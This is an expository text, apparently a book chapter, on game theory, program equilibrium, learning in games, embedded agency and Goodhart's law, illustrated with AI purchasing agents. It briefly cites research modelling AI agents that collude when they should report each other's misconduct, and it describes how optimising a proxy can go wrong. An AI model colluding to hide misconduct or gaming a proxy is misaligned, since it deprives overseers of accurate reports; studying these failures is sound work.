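A can justify playing top by expecting B to play right. B would play right if B expected bottom, A would play bottom if A expected left, and B would play left if B expected top. This brings the chain back to top, so it can repeat forever and justifies all four actions. A's middle and B's centre also justify each other, so every action in the table is rationalisable.

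Bernheim points out that if both players keep to the corners and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get from middle and centre. But a player whose opponent was equally likely to choose either corner action could get 5 by leaving the corners.

### Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Middle and centre form the only equilibrium in Bernheim's game. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

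The supplier game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent orders from the risky supplier and the other from the reliable one. In the third, each orders from the risky supplier with probability 0.375, which makes both suppliers worth 90 to the other agent.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. The players don't have to know that anyone else is rational, and knowing it would not by itself guarantee an equilibrium.

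If the players are unsure of each other's actions, the equilibrium consists of their beliefs about those actions. With two players, the beliefs form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what the other believes about their own action. With three or more, two players might still disagree about what a third will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger also require that any differences between the players' probabilities come from different information, and that their beliefs about each other's actions be common knowledge.

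These are demanding conditions, because in a simultaneous game nobody has seen the others' choices. Sometimes agents can predict those choices from history or custom. Suppose two factories must each choose between an old and a new standard for their parts. Each gains 2 if both adopt the new one, 1 if both keep the old one, and nothing if they differ. Both would prefer to adopt the new standard together, but a factory that thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to keep the old one should keep it too. Matching on either standard is an equilibrium, and rationality alone doesn't exclude either.

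In the economist Thomas Schelling's version, two people must meet in New York without having arranged where. In Bernheim's telling, locals go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, but a local who has to meet a tourist has no obvious place to go. Running the same software could serve as a shared culture for two purchasing agents. It would help them choose a common standard, but in the supplier game it would send them both to the same supplier.

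### Two faithful agents and two worse-off owners

In other games, rationality does determine what happens, and it leaves all the players worse off. Suppose a supplier has 100 parts that both factories need, and each part is worth €2 more than its price to either factory's owner. The supplier splits the stock equally unless only one factory pays a €60 priority fee, in which case that factory gets everything.

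| | Rival refuses the fee | Rival pays the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses the fee | 100, 100 | 0, 140 |
| Agent pays the fee | 140, 0 | 40, 40 |

Paying dominates refusing because it earns an agent's owner €140 rather than €100 if the other agent refuses, and €40 rather than €0 if the other agent pays. Both agents therefore pay, the supplier still splits the stock equally, and each owner ends up with €40 instead of the €100 they would have earned if both agents had refused. This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which refusing the fee is called *cooperating* and paying it is called *defecting*.

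Neither agent has made a mistake. Each has its owner's true utility function, knows the payoffs, can easily do the arithmetic and doesn't need to predict what the other will do. If only one owner noticed the problem and told their agent to refuse, that owner would get nothing. If both agents maximised the two owners' combined gain, both would refuse, but an owner who made this change alone would also get nothing.

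Cooperation is good for the players but not necessarily for anyone else. In this example, the supplier could see the buyers' cooperation as a cartel. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to model AI agents that should report each other's misconduct but might collude instead.

### Agents that can read each other's code

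The owners could escape the dilemma by signing a contract that binds each of them only if the other is bound too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives a similar example from retail: if sellers promise to match any competitor's price, none of them gains by undercutting the rest, and prices can stay at the monopoly level.

Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how software could make such a commitment. Each owner submits a program that can read the text of both programs before it acts. Suppose both owners submit a program that refuses the fee if the two texts are identical and pays it otherwise.

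The texts match, so both programs refuse, and each owner gets €100. If one owner submits anything else, the texts differ and the other owner's program pays. The owner who switched then gets €40 if the new program pays and nothing if it refuses, so neither owner gains by switching. The two programs are a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. They avoid an endless regress of predictions because they compare texts without running each other.

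Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player to, which is €40 here. For example, the programs could have one factory always refuse and the other pay half the time, for average gains of €50 and €120 respectively. The owner who gets €50 has no reason to switch, since any other program would bring at most €40. Two programs that always pay are also an equilibrium. Commitment makes cooperation possible, but the owners still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

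The owners also have to agree on the exact text. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a comment added to one copy is enough to make the programs defect. Two owners who independently wrote the same rule would almost certainly word it differently and get €40 each.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses logical proof instead of comparing program texts. A program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version that checks every proof up to a certain length and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

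Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each must prove that the other cooperates before cooperating itself. This is because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The statement "both programs cooperate" meets this condition, because if it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate. The 2016 paper adapts the theorem to programs whose proof search is limited.

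Another approach is to simulate the opponent by running its code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so comments in the code don't matter. Two of these programs could simulate each other forever, but giving each a small chance of acting without simulating prevents this. Suppose a program refuses the fee outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. Two such programs always refuse, after about 20 nested simulations on average. Against this program, an opponent that always pays gets only 0.05 × 140 + 0.95 × 40 = €45.

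In practice, an agent may know only that another agent comes from the same company, or how it answers a few questions. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, the less the programs could learn about each other, the less cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. Someone who wants agents to keep agreements should therefore make the agents easier to inspect, while someone who fears collusion should make them harder to inspect.

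### Finding an equilibrium can take too long

Even if the players could settle on one equilibrium, they might not be able to compute it. One method for two players is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability, then solve for the probabilities. There are 9 possible guesses when each player has two actions, and about 10^24 when each has 40.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for games with several players, so there is probably no fast general method for finding one. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games.

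A typical PPAD problem involves an enormous network of separate paths and loops. The task is to find an end of some path, given the start of one. An end must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding Nash equilibria would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though this is unproven.

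The result concerns the hardest games. A computer can use linear programming to efficiently solve two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The result still weakens equilibrium as a general standard of rationality, because an agent, like the chess program, may not have enough computation to meet it.

### Learning with little regret

Agents that play repeatedly can use a cheaper method, which only requires them to learn from their *regret*. In the earlier example of the port, regret compared actions in each possible state of the world. Here it compares an agent's record with the best single action in hindsight. If the agent played aₜ in round t and the others played bₜ, its regret after T rounds is

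Regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ), with both sums over t = 1 to T

Suppose the rival ordered from the risky supplier in six of ten months. The purchasing agent did so in five months, three of them the same as the rival's. It earned 3 × 80 + 2 × 96 + 5 × 90 = 882. Always using the reliable supplier would have earned 900, and always using the risky one would have earned 864, so the agent's regret is 900 − 882 = 18, or 1.8 a month.

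A simple rule keeps regret low whatever the others do. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η is a small positive number. The total includes what the action would have earned in rounds when the agent did something else. This rule has the same exponential form as Ortega and Braun's. With n actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen η, the agent's expected regret over T rounds is at most √(T ln n / 2). For two actions, this bound is about 0.06 per round after 100 rounds and 0.006 after 10,000.

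If every player's average regret approaches zero, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed action while the others continued as before.

The economist Robert Aumann had defined the stricter *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. In the supplier game, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which agent orders from the risky supplier. That agent earns 96 and would earn 90 by disobeying, while the other earns 90 and would earn 80 by disobeying. They average 93 each, compared with 90 in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

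Agents can learn to play a correlated equilibrium without a mediator by minimizing a finer kind of regret. For each pair of actions, this regret is how much better an agent would have done by playing the second every time it played the first. When each player has only two actions, as in the supplier game, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same.

Both results concern the record as a whole. In any particular month, the agents may still be changing their behaviour, and different histories can lead to different equilibria. The next section covers the separate question of whether agents that try to predict each other by Bayesian reasoning reach a Nash equilibrium.

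Agents that minimise regret also fail to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the rival does, an agent earns €40 less by refusing the fee than by paying it, so it learns to pay.

Acting on regret can be a mistake when the other agent reacts. Suppose the rival starts by refusing and then copies whatever the purchasing agent did the month before. An agent that always refuses earns €100 a month, but its regret grows by €40 a month, because paying would have earned €140 against the same refusals. If it acts on this regret and starts paying, it earns €140 the first month and €40 every later month.

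### Players who think only a few steps ahead

A purchasing agent that deals with people needs to predict what they will do, which may be far from any equilibrium. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 44 makes sense, and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

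When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in experiments published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37. Two thirds of that is about 25, so a player who chose the equilibrium would have guessed far too low.

The *level-k* model explains such guesses by limiting how many steps people reason. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) defines a level-0 player as one who doesn't think about the others, and a player at any higher level as one who gives the best response to players one level below. If level-0 players guess at random, their guesses average 50. In a large group, level-1 players therefore guess 33, level-2 players 22 and level-3 players 15. The guesses approach 0 only as the level rises without limit.

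In a related model, the *cognitive hierarchy*, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Someone who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42 and guesses 28.

More steps of reasoning don't always bring players closer to equilibrium. In the supplier game, suppose level 0 orders from the reliable supplier. Level 1 then chooses the risky one, level 2 chooses the reliable one, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. Two level-1 agents both order from the risky supplier and get 80 each, because each assumes that the other is at level 0 and will order from the reliable one.

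The alternation also makes it impossible to infer an agent's level from its choice. Zhang and Sarkar find the same problem in a negotiation game used to test language models. If level 0 claims seven of ten items, level 1 claims the remaining three and level 2 claims seven again. Even in a game without this problem, the predictions depend on the researcher's assumption about what level 0 does.

*Quantal response* models instead limit players by applying Ortega and Braun's rule with an even base distribution. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λ × the action's expected payoff), where λ takes the place of β. Players are therefore less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player's expected payoffs also reflect the others' mistakes.

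The parts game shows the difference from Nash equilibrium. If the fee is €60, each agent gains €40 more by paying than by refusing, whatever its rival does. With λ at 0.05 per euro, each agent pays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. If the fee rises to €98, the advantage of paying shrinks to €2 and the probability falls to about 52%. In the Nash equilibrium, both agents always pay at either fee.

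With the €60 fee, the mistakes even help the owners. Each owner gets half the parts on average and pays the fee 88% of the time, so each gains about €47 on average, compared with €40 if neither agent ever made a mistake.

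## Agents that must predict themselves and each other

In most models of rational choice, the agent is outside its environment, sending in actions and receiving observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to playing a video game. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and she doesn't have to think about herself because she isn't in the game.

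Real agents are *embedded*, meaning they are part of the world they act on. The purchasing agent runs on a computer in the factory, its rival may run a copy of the same software, and a supplier may be trying to predict them both. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store a complete model of that environment. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable and considers only computable environments, which makes it more powerful than anything in them. An embedded agent's own decision is also a fact about the world, one the agent might predict before deciding.

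### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It has to compare what would happen in each case. But if it knows its own program, it may be able to deduce which bill it will take, and then the other case is impossible. If it is certain to take the $10, the usual formula for the probability of an outcome *o* given that it takes the $5 is

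P(o | takes $5) = P(o and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

which is undefined.

Logical reasoning can go wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and receives whichever it takes. The agent knows its own program and the program of its environment. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements like "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

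Suppose the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0" has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.

So the statement is true if it is provable, and the agent can prove this. The statement is then provable by Löb's theorem, which also allowed two programs to prove that they would cooperate. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5. Giving it more time to think doesn't help, because it finds the proof through a long search.

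An agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever bill the proof supports would take the $10 here. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can also be short, and don't get much longer when the environment is harder to predict. In a complicated environment, the agent may find a misleading proof first.

Demski and Garrabrant use this example to argue that nobody has a good formal account of what it means to consider an action that one will not take. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck on this choice, and people have no trouble taking the $10.

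An agent that is somewhat uncertain about its own behaviour avoids dividing by zero, but its expectations can still be absurd. For example, an agent that always takes the left path might believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning at the time. It may always go left for this reason, without having learned anything about the path on the right.

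A designer could instead force the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. The agent would then get real evidence about what happens when it takes an action as an occasional experiment, but the results may be different when the action is its regular policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's program. Stealing once, as a random experiment, might do the applicant little harm, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse a single lapse. But an applicant whose normal policy was to steal would not get the job.

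### Betting on a digit of pi

Expected utility theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. This assumption, called *logical omniscience*, makes these problems worse, because a logically omniscient agent that knows its own program also knows what it will do.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with a version of Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. No realistic agent can calculate this digit. If there is no quick way to predict such digits, it seems rational to treat the digit as a coin toss and take the 0.6.

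*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not yet proved or disproved. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays €1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, if tickets betting that remote digits of pi are even stayed at €0.70, a trader could keep selling them for an average profit of €0.20 each. The prices must therefore settle near €0.50, unless a fast method can predict the digits.

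Oesterheld and colleagues explain that maximising expected utility with these probabilities fails because the agent would still need to know what would happen if it took other actions. In their example, option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A in this same problem and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would choose A would prefer B, and one that knew it would choose B would prefer A, so in either case its choice would contradict what it knew.

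Bounded optimality avoids part of this difficulty because the designer chooses the program in advance. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that the designer may face the same paradoxes, for example if someone else can predict which program the designer will choose.

### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory uses only the rewards that an agent actually receives. The agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. For each decision, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a list of *hypotheses*, which might include every program that runs within a certain time. Each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward for every decision.

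A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. As the number of rounds T grows, its average overestimate

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward)

must approach zero or stay below it.

The second condition applies to hypotheses that keep promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may reject such a hypothesis only if it has a reason, which it gets by sometimes following the hypothesis's recommendations. The hypothesis's record is

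Σ (reward − promise), over the rounds in which the agent tested it.

If the agent rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, this record must fall without limit.

For example, suppose that each round offers a choice between a bet on a new remote digit of pi and a guaranteed payment of *x*, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises *x*. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least *x*.

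Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, which is more than it promises, so its record rises. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 or any other number below 0.5.

In the long run, the agent must therefore estimate at least *x* or 0.5, whichever is higher. Since it must not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must bet when *x* is below 0.5 and take the payment when *x* is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis that predicted 0.9 for every bet would overestimate by an average of 0.4 per test, so after 100 tests its record would be about −40 and the agent would have good reason to ignore it.

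Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for *pseudo-random lotteries*. A fixed calculation may determine the payoffs of such a lottery, but no method within the agent's computing limits can pick out rounds in which they average more or less than some value μ. An agent offered this lottery every round will earn at least μ on average in the long run, just as if the payoffs were truly random.

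By a similar theorem, if the agent can efficiently identify an option guaranteed to give at least a certain reward, its average reward will eventually reach that amount. A money pump may take something from it at first, but the average loss per round shrinks to zero. In the paradoxical offer, the agent learns to take option A almost every time and earn 0.5. Its regret is then also about 0.5 per round, since B would have given 1 each time. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement of rationality, because reducing regret can mean reducing the rewards an agent gets.

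They also show how to build such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has an account and cannot bid more than it holds. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that keeps overestimating its rewards therefore runs out of money. Small regular allowances let even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

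The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. But Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, it must have more time than they do, so an agent of this kind is never one of its own hypotheses.

### Cooperation without reading code

In the parts game, agents that minimise regret learn to pay the priority fee, which leaves each owner with €40 instead of €100. Two boundedly rational inductive agents may learn to refuse to pay it.

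This is possible because the agents judge a hypothesis by its tests. Suppose both agents normally refuse but occasionally test hypotheses that recommend paying, always in the same rounds as each other. A hypothesis may predict the €140 that an agent earns by paying alone, but every test earns only €40 because the other agent is paying too. The hypothesis's record keeps getting worse, so both agents have a reason to keep refusing.

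Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result that many different patterns of play can be stable. In this game, each player can guarantee itself at most €40 with a single fixed action. For any distribution over pairs of actions that gives each player more than that, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will converge to a pattern of play arbitrarily close to it. The two agents might both refuse almost every time, both pay almost every time, or take turns being the only one to pay, which gives each an average of €70.

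In the usual folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment, but these agents care only about the present round. The theorem therefore shows that agents can learn to cooperate without foresight and without reading each other's programs. It guarantees an owner only that each agent will earn at least €40 on average in the long run, not that a particular pair will learn to cooperate.

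### Learning to predict another learner

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over its rival's possible strategies, updates it after each round, and plays the best response to what it now believes. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such agents eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

Their theorem is about a game that the players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions, and maximises its expected discounted reward. Each player's beliefs must also contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others really use. From some point on, play will then closely resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or try out actions at random.

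An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the rival's true strategy a probability above 0. This limits how much worse the agent can predict than someone who knew the strategy from the start. If the prior probability is 1/1,000, for example, the agent's predictions over the whole game score at most about 10 bits worse, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The limit holds however long the game lasts, but there is none if the prior probability is 0.

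Kalai and Lehrer's example uses a short list of strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the parts game, these strategies refuse the fee until some month *t*, or until the rival pays, and then pay forever. The list also includes a strategy that never pays first. If an agent expects its rival to start paying in month 10, its best response may be to start in month 9, which is also on the list. The two agents' best responses stay on the list whatever their priors. Both therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either refusing forever or paying forever.

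Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this no longer holds if the list also includes the strategy of copying the rival's last action, because the best response is then no longer on the list.

Adding the missing best response doesn't solve the problem, because it leads to a loop that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes. If agent 1's best response is missing from agent 2's list, adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore agent 2's best response. That new response may be missing from agent 1's list, and adding it there changes agent 1's best response again. To avoid this loop, the lists must already contain the best responses of agents that use those lists. Even AIXI's enormous list doesn't meet this requirement, because an environment containing a second AIXI is not computable.

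### Why random play is hard to learn

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that rational players can fail to learn to predict each other even in a simple game. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

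A rational player has no reason to choose at random unless heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If the first player thinks the second will show heads with probability 0.5001, it should always show heads. Foster and Young changed the payoffs by small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range. The probability that the two actions are then worth exactly the same is zero, so each player has a definite best action.

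If the second player could predict this action, it would show the opposite side and win every time. But the first player could then predict that and would switch, so they cannot both be rational and both predict correctly. Foster and Young concluded that, for almost all such changes to the payoffs, the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

John Nachbar had already found a related conflict in 1997. He showed that, in many games, no set of strategies can meet a few natural conditions at once. Two of these conditions are that players can learn any strategy in the set and that the set always contains a nearly best response. Another is that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, which takes only actions the random strategy would take with more than some minimum probability.

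### An oracle that may answer at random

If two programs predict each other by simulation, each may wait forever for the other to finish. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, a theoretical way to avoid this. These oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs without running them.

A program can ask the oracle whether some program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The programs may toss coins, and they may also consult the same oracle, so a program can ask about itself. The oracle must follow three rules:

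- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

The third rule prevents a paradox that would otherwise arise when a program queries an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The table gives the result for different oracles.

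| Oracle answers yes with probability | Program outputs 1 with probability | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 1 | 0 | no |

The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, where the oracle is allowed to randomise. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle is consistent for all such programs at once.

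If a program never outputs anything, the oracle may answer as if the missing probability belonged to 0, to 1, or partly to each. This freedom and the random answers limit the oracle's power. Leike and colleagues prove that it cannot in general determine whether a program will ever stop.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, A and B, with expected values V(A) and V(B) between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

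(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 0.5. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.3, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 0.5 and the oracle may pick one at random.

The best response is therefore a program that uses the oracle. Leike and colleagues consider the class of all programs with access to one reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the class. Each agent's prior can thus give positive probability to the other agents' actual strategies (a "grain of truth"), even though the agents are equally powerful.

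Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because there are only countably many of these programs, so one cannot change the payoffs by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle can also influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Nachbar's result doesn't apply because some random strategies on the list have no deterministic counterpart on it.

### Known and unknown games

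Leike and colleagues wrote that convergence in repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that this needed more work. The paper constructs the set of strategies explicitly and proves that Bayesian agents with suitable beliefs over it come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game. It also corrects the earlier claim that the agents must know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, agents that care almost only about the present round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

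If the agents don't know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds, and either could win every round by predicting the other. But both have dogmatic priors of the kind that Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI. They expect a reward of 0 forever if they deviate, so neither ever deviates and finds out that this is false.

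*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by adding exploration. The agent draws a possible environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can generate, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response approaches 1. The result holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't initially know that other agents exist.

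Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to *Self-AIXI*, an agent that chooses its next action by predicting how it would behave afterwards, instead of planning every later step. Earlier work assumed, without proof, that the agent's real strategy was among those it considered. With a reflective oracle, this assumption can hold.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Self-AIXI predicts itself but holds separate beliefs about itself and its environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead consider whole *universes*, each of which describes how both the agent and everything else behave. Such an agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about how similar agents will behave.

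Suppose the purchasing agent in the parts game believes there is a probability *s* that its rival will make the same choice it does. Refusing the fee is worth 100*s*, and paying is worth 40*s* + 140(1 − *s*) = 140 − 100*s*. The agent should refuse if *s* is greater than 0.7. If the rival is an exact copy, *s* is 1, so refusing is worth €100 and paying is worth €40.

This way of choosing follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent should hold the rival's probability of paying fixed, because the agent's choice cannot affect what the rival does. Paying is then worth €40 more, whatever that probability is. The two theories use the same payoffs and the same assumptions about how similar the agents are, but differ on whether a correlation that the agent does not cause should influence its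 choice.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents with a grain of truth about their universe converge towards a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent chooses the best response given its beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Beliefs about similarity arise from a prior that favours short programs. This prior gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other, because describing two agents that run the same code takes little more space than describing one.

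The word "subjective" is an important restriction because an agent that always refuses the fee can learn whether its rival also refuses, but never observes what the rival does when the agent pays. The agent could therefore hold a false belief about that case indefinitely, like the agent that never took the path on the right.

### How far this is from a working program

Demski and Garrabrant argue that such theories can be useful even if nobody can run them, just as computer scientists learn from abstract models of computation. That defence seems fair, but it depends on whether the idealised agent resembles a real one in the relevant respects.

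No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce answers that eventually get as close as one likes to the correct ones, though one never knows how close the current answers are. The algorithm in their proof tests tables of approximate answers and backtracks when it finds a table inconsistent. At stage *k*, a table covers *k* questions, and each answer is a probability in steps of 2^(−k). At stage 10, the algorithm runs each program for only ten steps, and there are 1,025^10, or about 10^30, possible tables, although it need not examine them all. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical".

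Even with better hardware, we would still have to assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. When several answers are consistent, two oracles may choose different ones, so agents that use different oracles could make incompatible predictions. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can predict universes containing programs that use the same inductor. The paper proves that this predictor exists, but the proof does not provide an efficient way to run it.

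Boundedly rational inductive agents are much closer to practice, because an ordinary computer could run the auction. But we can't tell from the theory how long the agent will take to learn. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance schemes, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(n × i²) in round *n*. The tenth hypothesis would then need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough for a bid of 0.5, if it won no auctions before that. Other schemes would be faster, but every scheme has to divide a shrinking allowance among all the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their theory can help build better systems.

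## What happens when the objective is only a proxy

The agents in the preceding sections usually had the right objective, but in practice most agents receive only a proxy for the principal's true utility. A proxy can work well while an agent makes modest improvements but fail when the agent optimises it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Overoptimisation* means raising a proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall.

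### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* failure occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so an agent that picks a high score also tends to pick a large error. Suppose the purchasing agent scores 100 suppliers. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and each score adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. The highest score will be about 135. On average, half of a score's distance from the mean is error, so this supplier's true value is about 118. The highest true value among the 100 is about 125, but the agent can't tell from the scores which supplier has it.

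Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest variant to handle, because an agent that knows the size of the errors can use Bayes' rule to correct its estimate from 135 to 118. The correction doesn't tell the agent which supplier is best, so it still loses about 7. But choosing the highest score remains the best it can do, and a wider search still helps, because the highest-scoring of 10,000 suppliers would be worth about 127.

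In *extremal* failure, pursuing a high score takes the agent outside the conditions in which the proxy worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Similarly, a supplier that offers a 10% discount may be efficient, while one that offers 80% may be selling counterfeits. An agent that has seen only small discounts has no data on what large ones indicate.

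*Causal* failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Test scores usually reflect learning, but students don't learn more when a teacher alters their scores. The agent's own actions can also break the connection between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planner who uses wind measurements to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.

In *adversarial* failure, other agents exploit the proxy for their own purposes. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If the purchasing agent ranks suppliers by how soon they report an order as shipped, a supplier can report the order before shipping it.

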